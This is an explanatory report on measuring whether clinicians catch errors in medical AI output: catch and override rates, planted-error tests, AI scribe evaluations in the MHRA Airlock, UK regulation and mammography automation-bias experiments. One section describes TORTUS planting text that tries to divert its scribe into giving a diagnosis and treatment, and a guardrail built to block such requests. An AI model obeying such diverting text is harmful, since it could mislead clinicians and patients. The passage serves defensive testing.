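# Assessing human oversight and explainability of medical AI software after deployment

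## How to measure whether clinicians catch the software's errors

Much medical AI software enters care on the condition that a clinician checks its output, such as a draft note or a mark on a mammogram, and can reject it. Only a count of errors can show whether clinicians reject the right outputs. A hospital can show an inspector that a clinician signs off every output, has been trained on automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong), and has a reject button on the screen, but the clinician may still miss errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts such checklists with empirical tests, in which people oversee a system for a set period and investigators record whether they detect its faulty outputs. It describes checklists as cheap and possibly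 ineffective, and empirical tests as expensive and hard to carry over from one setting to another.

Ordinary hospital monitoring does not measure how often clinicians notice the software's errors. In Britain, *Monitoring the safety and effectiveness of digital technologies (real-world monitoring)* is the guidance for hospitals and practices from the MHRA, the device regulator. It requires continuous monitoring for drift (the decline in a model's accuracy as patients or diseases change) but includes no measure of how often clinicians notice the model's errors.

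### Three rates and an invented example

Take "override" to mean that the clinician rejects or changes an output, and let p be the share of outputs that are wrong. Three rates then describe the review (the vertical bar means "given that"):

- catch rate: h = P(override | output wrong)
- false override rate: f = P(override | output correct)
- override rate: o = P(override) = p·h + (1 − p)·f

Evaluators can calculate the override rate from the software's log at almost no cost, because they don't need to know which outputs were wrong. The catch rate and the false override rate do require that information, and obtaining it accounts for most of the expense of measuring oversight.

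Suppose that clinicians always supply the right answer when they override a wrong output, and always introduce an error when they override a correct one. The share of outputs that are wrong after review is then p(1 − h) + (1 − p)f. The table applies this formula to 10,000 outputs with a false override rate of 1%. All its figures are invented.

| | Wrong outputs | Caught | False overrides | Errors after review | Override rate |
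|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% wrong, 60% caught | 200 | 120 | 98 | 178 | 2.18% |
| 2% wrong, 40% caught | 200 | 80 | 98 | 218 | 1.78% |
| 1% wrong, 60% caught | 100 | 60 | 99 | 139 | 1.59% |

Without review, a 2% error rate would let 200 errors reach patients in 10,000 cases. If clinicians catch 60% of them, the total falls to 178, of which clinicians missed 80 and introduced 98. If they catch only 40%, the total is 218, and the hospital would do better without the review. Yet the override rate falls only from 2.18% to 1.78% between these two scenarios. A change in the mix of patients could easily produce or conceal that difference of 40 overrides.

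In the bottom row, the software has improved and the clinicians are as vigilant as before, yet the override rate is lower than in the hospital where vigilance collapsed. An inspector who had only the override rates would pick the wrong hospital as the one where vigilance collapsed. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reach the same conclusion about research practice. Eight of the 22 experiments they reviewed reported how often people agreed with the AI (one minus the override rate). Raees and Papangelis point out that agreement doesn't show whether reliance was appropriate unless we also know whether the advice was correct.

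The improved software also leaves 139 errors with clinician review, compared with 100 without review. Review reduces the total number of errors only when p·h exceeds (1 − p)·f, so the catch rate h must be greater than f(1 − p)/p. With a false override rate f of 1%, clinicians must catch more than 49% of errors when 2% of outputs are wrong, and more than 99% when 1% are. As the software improves, clinicians must therefore catch a larger share of its errors to make up for the same false override rate. A regulator that collected only catch rates could not tell whether review was removing more errors than it added.

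The analysis so far counts a wrong appointment date and a tenfold overdose as one error each. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by how much it reduces both the likelihood and the severity of harm. Accounting for severity can reverse the table's conclusions about whether review is worthwhile. If an AI error that survives review does ten times the harm of a false override, review is worth having in every row. Measured in units of one false override, the harm at the 2% error rate is 2,000 without review, 898 with a 60% catch rate and 1,298 with a 40% catch rate. In the bottom row, review reduces the harm from 1,000 to 499.

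That weighting would be wrong for cancer detection, where overriding a correct alarm means missing a tumour. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports 45 cancers missed by the second reader in 1,760 screening observations. Both readers missed 32 of these, and in the other 13 the AI correctly marked a lesion but the human second reader dismissed it. Evaluators therefore have to set the weights before the data come in, because the choice can decide the result. They also need to break down the catch rate by severity, because a clinician who catches 120 of 180 trivial errors and none of 20 dangerous ones has an overall catch rate of 60%.

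### Discrimination and caution

A clinician can raise the catch rate by overriding more of everything. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that deals with people picking out faint signals from noise, separates that kind of caution from real skill at telling wrong outputs from correct ones. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to oversight in general, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the formulas for people checking AI-assisted work:

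- sensitivity: d′ = z(h) − z(f)
- response criterion: c = −½ [z(h) + z(f)]

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 1% becomes −2.33. A higher d′ means that the clinician is better at telling the software's errors from its correct outputs. A higher c means that the clinician needs more evidence before overriding the software.

In the invented example, d′ falls from 2.58 to 2.07 and the criterion rises from 1.04 to 1.29 when clinicians catch 40% of errors instead of 60%. In the row with the improved software, d′ stays at 2.58, as it should, because the clinicians have not changed.

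If the catch rate falls from 60% to 40% and the false override rate falls from 1% to 0.23%, d′ stays at 2.58 and only the criterion changes, rising to 1.54. Total errors fall from 178 to about 143. Whether the clinicians have become complacent or sensible again depends on how the two kinds of error are weighted. The standard result is that an override is worthwhile when the evidence is at least (1 − p)/(p·w) times likelier under a wrong output than under a correct one, where p is the software's error rate and w is the harm of a surviving AI error relative to a false override. At a 2% error rate, this threshold is 49 if the harms are equal and 4.9 if a surviving error is ten times worse. The original rates imply that clinicians were using a threshold of 14.5, and the lower rates imply one of about 54. The higher threshold is close to ideal if the harms are equal, but if a surviving error is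 ten times worse, it leads clinicians to override far too rarely.

Small tests cause two problems with these formulas. First, they often produce a rate of exactly 0 or 1, for which z is infinite. The usual correction adds half a count to the numerator and one to the denominator, so ten catches out of ten become 10.5/11. Second, they give imprecise estimates. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, calculate that 100 wrong and 100 correct cases estimate d′ with a standard error of about 0.25 when the reviewer catches half the errors and falsely overrides 5% of the correct cases. By the same approximation, the standard error is nearer 0.4 at the 1% false override rate of the invented example, because 100 correct cases yield about one false override. Two tests of that size could not reliably distinguish a d′ of 2.58 from one of 2.07, though two tests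 with 1,000 correct cases and 100 wrong ones just about could.

### Asking for the clinician's own answer first

A caught error may mean that the clinician saw through the advice, or that the clinician had already made up their mind and ignored it. A missed error is just as ambiguous. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, resolve this by making people answer twice, once before they see the AI's output and once after. They then compute two ratios:

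- relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was at first wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person ends up right
- relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was at first right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person ends up right

In the invented example, suppose that the clinician's own first answer was right for 150 of the 200 wrong outputs, and that the clinician kept it in 115 of those cases. In the other 50, the clinician's first answer was wrong, but the clinician still reached the right answer in 5. The catch rate is still 60%, and relative self-reliance is 115/150, or 77%. Knowing the first answers also lets us divide the 80 misses into two groups. In 35, the clinician abandoned a correct answer for the software's wrong one, which is automation bias. In the other 45, the clinician would have been wrong anyway, so warnings about over-trusting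 the software would not have helped those patients.

Schemmer and colleagues exclude the latter cases from their ratios because, when the advice matches the clinician's first answer, nobody can tell whether the clinician relied on it. That is reasonable for a study of reliance, but a safety regulator has to count these cases because the error harms the patient whether the clinician or the software made it first. The ratios can therefore supplement the catch rate but not replace it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) also uses the first answer to compare the human-AI pair with the human alone, the AI alone, and the best possible combination of the two.

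There is little evidence on how well these measures work with clinicians. Schemmer and colleagues tested theirs on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were fake with help from an AI that was wrong half the time by design. Highlighting the words behind the AI's verdict raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%, while relative self-reliance changed little, from 72% to 69%. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices.

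A regulator should see the two rates separately, whichever pair it adopts. In the experiments in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance (following the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong) by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. A manufacturer could truthfully report the overall gain alone, and a regulator concerned only with wrong advice would not learn that explanations had shown no clear benefit there.

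The two-answer method also changes what it measures. Requiring a first answer is a form of "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept advice. Raees and Papangelis list it among the few interventions that improve reliance. If the product shows its output straight away in daily use, a two-answer test will probably overstate how well clinicians catch its errors. For some products there is no first answer to collect. For example, a doctor who uses note-writing software, such as that of the British company TORTUS, has written nothing before the draft appears.

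### Re-reading ordinary outputs

The most direct way to obtain the rates is to draw a random sample of real outputs and have independent experts determine the correct answer for each case without seeing the AI's output or the clinician's response. Comparing the experts' answers with the log then gives h and f for normal work rather than for a test.

The main obstacle is the number of outputs that experts must re-read. Estimating a catch rate h to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence takes n = 1.96² × h(1 − h)/0.10² errors, or about 93 if h is 60%. If 2% of outputs are wrong, the experts must re-read about 4,650 to find that many errors. If the software improves and only 1% are wrong, they must re-read about 9,300. Detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 40%, with the conventional 80% chance of success, takes roughly 97 errors in each of the two periods compared. These figures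 are minimums because they treat outputs as independent, whereas one careless reviewer may account for a run of misses.

Re-reading only the overridden outputs takes less work, but it can't show how many errors clinicians missed. In the first row of the table, it would establish that 120 of the 218 overrides, or 55%, were justified, but it would not find the 80 errors among the 9,782 outputs that clinicians accepted.

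Blinding matters more here than in most audits, because the AI's output influences the records and expert readings normally used to establish the right answer. The signed record is the worst choice of reference. If it defines the right answer, each of the 80 missed errors counts as a correct output and each of the 98 false overrides counts as a catch. The catch rate is then 100% and the false override rate is zero, whatever the clinicians did. The problem is milder when an expert re-reads the cases but can see the AI's output. Suppose that such readers accept half of the errors that the first clinician missed. The audit then finds 160 errors instead of 200, with 120 caught, and reports a catch rate of 75% when the true rate is 60%. This bias always raises the measured catch rate, and it grows with the persuasiveness of the software.

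Hindsight can also distort the labels. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) cites estimates of missed cancers on earlier mammograms that range from 10% to 35%, depending in part on whether the person re-reading the image knew that a cancer had later appeared.

Following patients over time can show whether a diagnosis was right without relying on any reader's opinion, but it is slow. Evans and colleagues counted a mammogram as normal only after at least two further years without cancer. Follow-up is also selective. When the AI and the clinician agree that nothing is wrong, nobody orders a biopsy, so an error surfaces only if the disease later becomes apparent. Many errors in notes, triage or dosing never lead to a distinct outcome.

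In shadow running, the software processes real cases while clinicians work without seeing its output. This gives cleaner labels because the AI cannot have influenced anyone. It measures the software's error rate and the clinicians' unaided accuracy on the same cases, but not the catch rate, since clinicians have no output to check. Its value lies in comparison with live use. If the AI gets 200 cases wrong in shadow weeks and clinicians get 150 of them right, but they get only 120 of a similar 200 right in live weeks, seeing the output is making them less accurate on such cases. Gan and Gan propose the equivalent for staff who check work with an automated aid, testing the same people with and without it.

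### Planted errors

When natural errors are too rare, an assessor can run a planted-error test, giving clinicians a mix of outputs known to be wrong and outputs known to be correct. Planting 93 errors provides as large a sample of errors as re-reading 4,650 outputs with a 2% error rate, and it avoids later disputes about which outputs were wrong.

Evans and colleagues did something similar before the present generation of AI. Over nine months, they inserted 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the normal screening work of 14 radiologists at a Boston hospital. The cases carried fictitious names, dates of birth and identity numbers. All the radiologists had given written consent, and the hospital's ethics board had approved the study. A radiologist who tried to file a final abnormal report on a test case then learned that it was a test. None reported recognising a test case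 beforehand.

The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers in the clinic. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, though that difference could be chance. The paper's main explanation is rarity, since people who seldom meet a target become less willing to report one. Applying the formulas above to the pooled rates gives a criterion of −0.28 in the laboratory and 0.16 in the clinic, which fits that explanation. But d′ is also lower in the clinic, at 1.37 compared with 1.79, so discrimination may have suffered too. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because there were only 50 cancers and the setting changed along with the cancer rate. Still, the higher miss rate in the clinic is a reason to worry about certifying oversight from a one-day test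 in which half the outputs are wrong. Later experiments that gave mammographers deliberately wrong AI advice also took place outside routine screening.

Airports have routinely tested screeners with planted threats for decades. Baggage X-ray machines use threat image projection to insert stored images of guns, knives and bombs into pictures of real passengers' bags. Screeners get an immediate message when they catch one. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes another message that appears when they miss one. In Britain the practice is part of the national aviation security programme, and a contractor, QinetiQ, checks the quality of the image libraries for the regulator and the transport ministry (*Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*). A medical regulator could copy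 this arrangement so that manufacturers do not choose the errors used to test the clinicians who review their products' output.

The best evidence on whether such tests work comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, which analysed 1.2 million test images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who caught more test images also did better in covert trials, when auditors tried to carry real prohibited items through. But the catch rate on test images overstated performance on real objects, partly because some of the images look artificial. Scores also rose slowly over the four years, and it is unclear from the study whether screeners had improved or had come to recognise the images. A library of planted errors therefore needs regular replacement, and its catch rate is safer to use for tracking change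 than for estimating the share of real errors caught.

Buser and colleagues also worked out how many test images are needed to score a screener fairly. About 100 per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation between people's scores reflected real differences. They advise at least 0.8 where a low score has consequences for the individual, which took between 159 and 324 images depending on the half-year. The Boston radiologists saw an average of eight test cases each in nine months. The results can therefore describe a department or a product but cannot rank individual doctors at any rate of planting that a clinic would tolerate. Saying so at the outset ought to make consent easier to obtain.

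A planted error that a clinician misses, such as a wrong dose in a real patient's record, may reach the patient, a risk that projecting an image of a gun onto a harmless bag does not carry. Two safeguards address this. The first is to plant errors only in the records of simulated patients, which the hospital blocks from any real use, as in Boston. The second is to plant the error in a real case and have the software reveal it as soon as the clinician signs, before anything passes to the record, the pharmacy or the patient. The software then shows its genuine output and requires a fresh review, just as airport screeners who catch a projected image must already inspect the bag again without it. Using real cases gives more realistic results, but the interlock that holds back the planted error must never fail, and for urgent decisions even a few seconds of false information may be unacceptable.

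Gan and Gan note that planted errors measure only how well clinicians detect the kinds of error planted. *For the record*, a 2026 review of AI note-writing, concludes that omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing. A library containing only wrong drug names would therefore overstate how well doctors check notes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends including true but surprising statements alongside the errors, because a test that scores only caught errors rewards clinicians for flagging outputs indiscriminately. The airport in Buser's study had no usable record of false alarms, so neither d′ nor the criterion could be calculated there.

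Clinicians who know they are being tested may also check more carefully. Concealing the whole programme would reduce this effect, but staff could not consent to it and the hospital would probably lose their goodwill. The workable compromise is to get general consent in advance and then plant occasional cases without announcing them. Airport screeners likewise know that test images will come, but not when. Even so, the programme changes what it measures. Airports value test images partly because screeners see threats less rarely and stay more alert. The catch rate that a hospital measures with planted errors may therefore be higher than the rate at a hospital that uses the same software without them.

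### Site comparisons and indirect signals

A manufacturer with logs from fifty hospitals can easily see which of them has an override rate far from the rest. An unusual rate is only a reason to investigate, because equally vigilant clinicians had rates of 2.18% and 1.59% in the invented figures. Sending the same planted cases to every site removes differences in patients and software performance, so a gap between sites is then most likely due to the reviewers and their working conditions.

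Hospitals can also record how long the reviewer had the output open, whether they looked at the source material, and how much they changed. Researchers who study AI-drafted replies to patients' messages often use edit distance, which counts the changes between draft and final text but does not distinguish a corrected dose from a trimmed greeting. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians in live pilots used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they sent. The drafts tended to be longer than clinicians' own replies, so much of that editing may have been shortening.

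Review time has the same weakness, though very short times are more useful. *For the record* summarises simulations in which clinicians took 4.5 minutes on average to edit a draft note. If a long note is signed four seconds after it opens, that is good evidence that nobody read it. But the doctor may have been on the telephone while a note stayed open for four minutes, so the longer time is very weak evidence that the doctor read it.

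## AI-written clinical notes and summaries in Britain: is the clinician still checking?

An ambient scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. It transcribes the conversation, then uses a large language model (LLM, the kind of AI behind chatbots) to turn the transcript into a structured note or referral letter. The clinician then reads the draft, corrects it and signs it into the patient's record, where other doctors will rely on it.

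The draft may contain things that nobody said. In a test by TORTUS, one note listed a history of desk work and no known exposure to chemicals or asbestos. Nothing in the transcript supported this, and a doctor who believed it might rule out an asbestos-related lung disease too early. Another note included advice to seek help if symptoms got worse, although the clinician had given none. Other drafts leave out details that were said, such as a drug allergy. An LLM may also add a diagnosis that the clinician never made. That can mislead the next doctor, and it takes the scribe beyond its intended purpose (the manufacturer's statement of what the software is for, on which its regulation depends).

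### TORTUS: two safeguards on simulated and real notes

TORTUS measured invented content in tests it ran and analysed itself as part of the AI Airlock. In this regulatory sandbox, the MHRA works with developers to see how well the device rules suit real products. The second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 with seven candidates. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) contains the candidates' own accounts.

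Its scribe has two safeguards. The Shell compares each passage of the draft with the source material and removes or rewrites anything unsupported. The Context Guardrail screens the extra information that clinicians can type in, and is meant to block requests outside the software's purpose, such as asking for a treatment plan.

The company first tested all four combinations of the two safeguards on 100 simulated consultations, adding text designed to divert the software from its task. One such text asked for the most likely diagnosis and a recommended treatment. The company then tested the same combinations in a shadow run on live transcripts of real consultations, without storing the transcripts or affecting the notes clinicians received.

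To score a note, TORTUS split it into passages and picked out those that the transcript did not support. Another LLM, GPT-5.2, then judged whether each unsupported passage could affect a diagnosis, prescription or other clinical decision. A note was flagged as possibly out of scope if it contained even one such passage. Precision, a simpler measure, is the share of passages supported by the transcript or the clinician's typed context.

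| Safeguards on | Simulated notes flagged | Real notes flagged | Real passages flagged | Precision in real notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56% | 39% | 2.9% | 0.970 |
| Context Guardrail only | 42% | 30% | 2.8% | 0.971 |
| Shell only | 13% | 17% | 1.1% | 0.990 |
| Both | 10% | 20% | 1.2% | 0.989 |

The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) gives a fall from 39% to 20% with guardrails active, but also reports that the Context Guardrail had no significant effect in real use. These findings are compatible because the Shell accounts for the fall. The figure was 17% with the Shell alone, so the Guardrail added nothing to the reduction. The Guardrail did help in the simulated consultations, because TORTUS had planted the kind of instruction it exists to block. Real users typed into the box in only 15% of consultations, and rarely tried to redirect the software. The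 drop from 39% to 30% with the Guardrail alone is still odd. TORTUS tested the significance of the change in the share of passages flagged, which barely moved, and not in the share of notes.

The 39% is easy to overinterpret, because a flagged note is roughly a note with at least one unsupported statement, and seldom one that offers a diagnosis. Without safeguards, 3.0% of passages in real notes lacked support, and GPT-5.2 flagged 2.9%. With both safeguards on, the figures were 1.1% and 1.2%. The samples differ (1,745 consultations for precision and 580 for the flags), but the figures are so close that GPT-5.2 probably flagged nearly every unsupported passage as capable of affecting care. In the simulated notes with both safeguards on, TORTUS found diagnosis-related content in 0.3%, prescription-related content in 1% and other content in 12%. The 12% conflicts with the overall rate of 10%,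 but the order of the three categories is clear enough.

Precision doesn't measure what a note leaves out. A note that recorded only the patient's reason for coming could score 1.0 while omitting everything else that mattered. TORTUS considered testing for omissions but decided against it because it would have overcomplicated the analysis. So we don't know whether the Shell, which works partly by deleting text, also deletes true statements.

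These are also error rates for drafts. They don't measure the catch rate, because TORTUS did not compare the drafts with the notes clinicians signed. They suggest that the catch rate would take less work to measure here than in the invented example above. If 20% of drafts contain an unsupported statement, a doctor who signs 20 notes a day sees about four such drafts, even though 99 passages in 100 are sound. An auditor who needs 93 faulty drafts would have to re-read about 465 notes, compared with 4,650 when 2% of outputs are wrong.

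The auditor would also need to know what the doctor and patient had said, but TORTUS does not routinely keep audio, transcripts or notes. When its automatic checks flag a poor note, a clinical administrator has at most 14 days to review it before the system deletes the data.

A shadow run could get round this. The manufacturer could apply the same support check to the draft and the signed version, and keep only the counts. For example, if 200 of 1,000 drafts contained an unsupported passage (hypothetical figures) and it remained in 120 of the signed notes, the catch rate for invented content would be 40%. The checker's mistakes would affect the estimate, and a passage that the clinician cut for brevity would count as a catch, so experts would still have to re-read a sample. But a regulator could reasonably ask for this estimate from any manufacturer that already runs such a check.

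### Safe Summarisation: when one AI marks another's work

NHS England took its own prototype, Safe Summarisation, through the same phase of the Airlock. The tool condenses the notes from a hospital stay into a draft summary for discharge letters, handovers and clinical coding. It first copies relevant quotations and uses text matching to check them against the notes. It then writes the summary from those quotations and lists points for the user to check. The user sees the summary and the list alongside the original notes, and can accept each section, send it for editing or have a clinician rewrite it.

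That list might lead clinicians to the real errors, or they might assume that nothing else needs checking. A planted-error test could show which happens by comparing how often clinicians catch errors on the list with how often they catch errors missing from it. NHS England's tests could not show this because they used synthetic notes and involved no clinicians working under time pressure.

For routine monitoring, NHS England proposed having an LLM score the summaries for qualities such as completeness, readability and groundedness (whether the source notes support the text). To test whether the scores would reveal a change in the patients, the team introduced a new disease halfway through a four-week run. The scores did not reveal it. The summarising LLM could infer enough from the surrounding symptoms to produce a passable summary, and the LLM judging that summary had no more information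 about the disease. Completeness fell only in what NHS England called a forced example, where the team removed the symptoms and presenting complaints and left little but direct references to the disease.

The scores had other problems. When the team ran the same notes through the system 500 times, completeness scores varied widely, while groundedness stayed at 1.0. NHS England took the steady groundedness score as a sign that the guardrails were working. That may be right, but an LLM judge that could not detect faults would produce the same result, and the team had not yet calibrated theirs. The MHRA programme report concludes that LLM judging is not sufficient assurance on its own. TORTUS's figures of 39% and 20% also depend on an LLM's judgement, so the same caution applies to them.

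NHS England's second way of measuring completeness is more promising for a regulator because it looks for omissions. Clinicians helped to write 49 questions that a good summary should answer. An LLM answers each question twice, first from the full notes and then from the summary, and software scores how closely the two answers agree in meaning. If the notes contain an answer that the summary lacks, the score is zero. Any case with a score below 0.40 goes to a person. The method will miss an omission if no question covers the missing information or if the LLM overlooks it in the notes. Still, an auditor could use the same questions to check the summaries that clinicians have signed and learn which omissions they had corrected.

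NHS England had also planned to test for over-reliance by looking for clinicians and coders who spent much less time reviewing summaries or changed much less in them. It did not complete the test because it ran short of time and had no established group of users.

### Oversight as a risk control that can weaken

The MHRA's programme report nevertheless draws the general conclusion that human review changes over a device's life. It advises manufacturers that rely on review as a risk control to reassess it, as they would any other control, when its effectiveness changes. The report also recommends that manufacturers use post-market surveillance (the collection and analysis of safety and performance data on a device after it goes on sale) to check whether oversight remains meaningful, and that the MHRA consider guidance on how to demonstrate meaningful oversight.

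No Airlock project measured a decline in clinicians' scrutiny. Workshop participants raised it as a risk, reasoning that people check less carefully once they trust accurate software. The programme report mentions TORTUS's precision of 0.989 in the same sentence as their remark, which could make the decline look like a finding about TORTUS. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*, an account of the discussion of Safe Summarisation in February 2026, states that it is not MHRA policy. The participants' worry is plausible, since the Boston radiologists missed more cancers when cancers were rare, but that experiment did not track vigilance as trust in a machine grew.

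The conclusion about reassessment holds whether or not oversight has declined. A risk control ought to have a stated effect, a test of that effect and a response if the test fails. Suppose a manufacturer assumes in its risk file that clinicians remove the unsupported statements from 60% of the drafts that contain them. If 20% of drafts are affected, 800 of every 10,000 signed notes will still contain one. If the catch rate drops to 40%, the number rises to 1,200, even though the software has not changed. The MHRA's report does not specify a minimum catch rate or how often to measure it. Workshop participants suggested that a change in the quality of oversight could count as a type of change that needs managing. This would cover an unplanned decline as well as the planned reduction in clinician confirmation that DeepX, a maker of skin-lesion triage software, wanted to explore.

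When the MHRA's expert committee discussed acceptable error levels, some members thought automated transcription should make fewer than one error in 100, while clinicians pointed out that nobody could guarantee 99% accuracy from them either. TORTUS's real-world precision falls just short of that threshold, with 1.1 unsupported passages in 100, although passages in a note and transcription errors are different units. The programme report favours a framework that combines the frequency of errors with their severity, which precision does not measure.

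### What review time and edit depth can reveal

The MHRA suggests monitoring indirect signals, chiefly review time and edit depth. A project associated with Safe Summarisation recorded edit depth, defined as the number of changes a user makes before accepting a summary. The project's edit depth data showed the effect of a model change that had made the summaries worse for users. A fall in edit depth is much harder to interpret. NHS England says that tired users may have started to over-rely on the tool, or the tool may have become better at producing what users want. It acknowledges that telling these causes apart will take further studies.

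Separate information about the drafts would narrow the possible reasons why clinicians edit fewer of them. For example, if a check for unsupported statements flags 20% of drafts in both January and June, while the share of drafts that clinicians change drops from 50% to 30%, a reduction in invented content cannot explain the fall. But clinicians may have stopped rewording sentences because a new template suits them, and TORTUS's users have hundreds of templates. The manufacturer would then have to look at whether clinicians were leaving more of the flagged passages in their notes.

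Review time is similarly ambiguous, because it falls when people stop reading but also when they learn where to look in a familiar layout or when the notes get shorter. Workshop participants also suggested watching for a drop in user feedback, though users may send less feedback because they have found fewer faults. Averages can hide a single clinician who signs everything unread. Finding that person requires data on identifiable users, which raised data-protection questions that NHS England had not resolved.

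### Drafting software outside device law

Many scribes may never have to produce this evidence. Under the MHRA's guidance *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (29 July 2026), a product is not a medical device if its sole purpose is to transcribe or summarise a consultation, organise what was said into structured data, suggest codes for conditions someone named aloud, or draft a letter or discharge summary. It is a medical device if the manufacturer designs it to suggest diagnoses, advertises it as a guide to treatment, or lets it save notes and order tests without a clinician's review.

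Under the guidance, hallucinations alone do not change a product's status, because unintended output does not create a new intended purpose. The guidance still expects manufacturers to design products that behave consistently with their stated purpose. TORTUS, however, had argued from its 39% figure that classification by intended purpose alone may not be enough for software that can drift into clinical decisions.

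In all five of the guidance's examples of products that are not devices, a clinician reviews the output. However, the guidance does not require anyone to show that the review works, and it does not cover the safe use of such products. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, in an account of a separate discussion about intended purpose, explains that products that are not devices carry no post-market surveillance duties under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. The advice to monitor oversight through post-market surveillance therefore does not legally bind their manufacturers. This could also affect Safe Summarisation, which NHS England had intended to certify as a Class I device, the lowest-risk class, because one of the guidance's five examples is a voice product that drafts discharge summaries from the patient's record for a clinician to edit.

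Some scribes remain regulated. TORTUS described its product in the Airlock as a self-certified Class I device. The *AI Scribe Regulatory Status Tracker 2026 (Living Reference)* (2026), a list kept by the private company iatroX, records the product as having Class IIa certification from 24 June 2026. Class IIa devices must be certified by an outside body.

For products outside device law, responsibility for checking falls mainly on the deployer, the hospital or practice that uses the software. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to NHS organisations on the day of the guidance, makes users responsible for reviewing and approving AI-generated information before anyone relies on it for care. It tells boards to consider automation bias, monitor risks continuously and secure contractual rights to audit compliance and monitor performance,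 including when the AI model changes. A hospital could use those rights to demand the comparison of drafts with signed notes, if it asks before signing the contract.

The guidance drew objections. The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* points out that suppliers previously needed Class I registration to join the NHS's registry of self-certified voice products. Doctors and patient advocates quoted in BMJ Group's *AI scribes* object that the arrangement relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess.

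Incident reports are unlikely to fill the gap. The MHRA received only five reports about voice products through its Yellow Card scheme in one 12-month period to the start of May, according to Health Service Journal figures cited by Patient Safety Learning. They concerned incorrect information, file-saving errors and patient consent. Experts told the journal that many providers did not know about the scheme or were too busy to use it. Even providers that use the scheme cannot report errors their clinicians miss.

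The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates patient safety in England, has opened an inquiry into ambient voice technology. HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* says that adoption is accelerating before the safety implications are fully understood, and that national work has concentrated more on efficiency than on risk. The investigators will examine how the technology has contributed or might contribute to harm, what risks it poses, and how people locally and nationally understand accountability for its safety. They expect to report in summer 2027. The inquiry focuses on acute hospital care for adults, so it may reveal less about general practice, where doctors also use scribes.

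## Breast screening: experiments with wrong AI advice and a trial of outcomes

In breast screening, unlike in note-writing, researchers can usually learn eventually what the right answer was. Pathologists examine tissue from women who need a biopsy, and cancer registries record the cancers that screening missed. Researchers have used these answers in experiments that give radiologists wrong AI advice and count how often they follow it. They have also tracked screened women and counted their cancers. The experiments suggest that human oversight works poorly, although patients appear to have done well in the main trial.

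European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each screening mammogram (an X-ray of the breasts). In some programmes the second radiologist can see the first one's verdict. Difficult cases go to a consensus meeting, which decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. But double reading takes a great deal of time from specialists who are in short supply, and nearly all the images are normal.

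AI can enter this process in several places:

- triage: a risk score decides whether one radiologist or two will read the images
- second reader: the software's verdict replaces that of one radiologist
- marker: the software outlines suspicious areas on the image while the radiologist reads it

The choice of when to show radiologists the AI's result affects how easily it can mislead them. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists did not see the result when they read the images. Images above a set risk score went to the consensus meeting even if no radiologist had picked them out. This design had two advantages over showing marks and scores during reading: automation bias could arise only in the meeting, and the log held every radiologist's own first answer, which Schemmer and colleagues had to collect specially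 in their experiment.

### Experiments with wrong advice

In the best-known experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for describing breast images, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The group sizes below come from a Radiological Society of North America press release, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

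| Experience | Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures convert roughly into the rates used to measure oversight. When the suggestion is right, any other answer is a false override, so the inexperienced group's false override rate was 20.3%. When the suggestion is wrong, the share of correct ratings gives only the minimum catch rate, because a reader can reject the suggestion and still choose another wrong category. Unless the inexperienced readers often did that, they rejected right and wrong suggestions about equally often.

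A reader can assign the wrong BI-RADS category without missing a cancer. The study also had no unaided readings for comparison, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging. Readers might have misjudged some of those 12 images even without advice.

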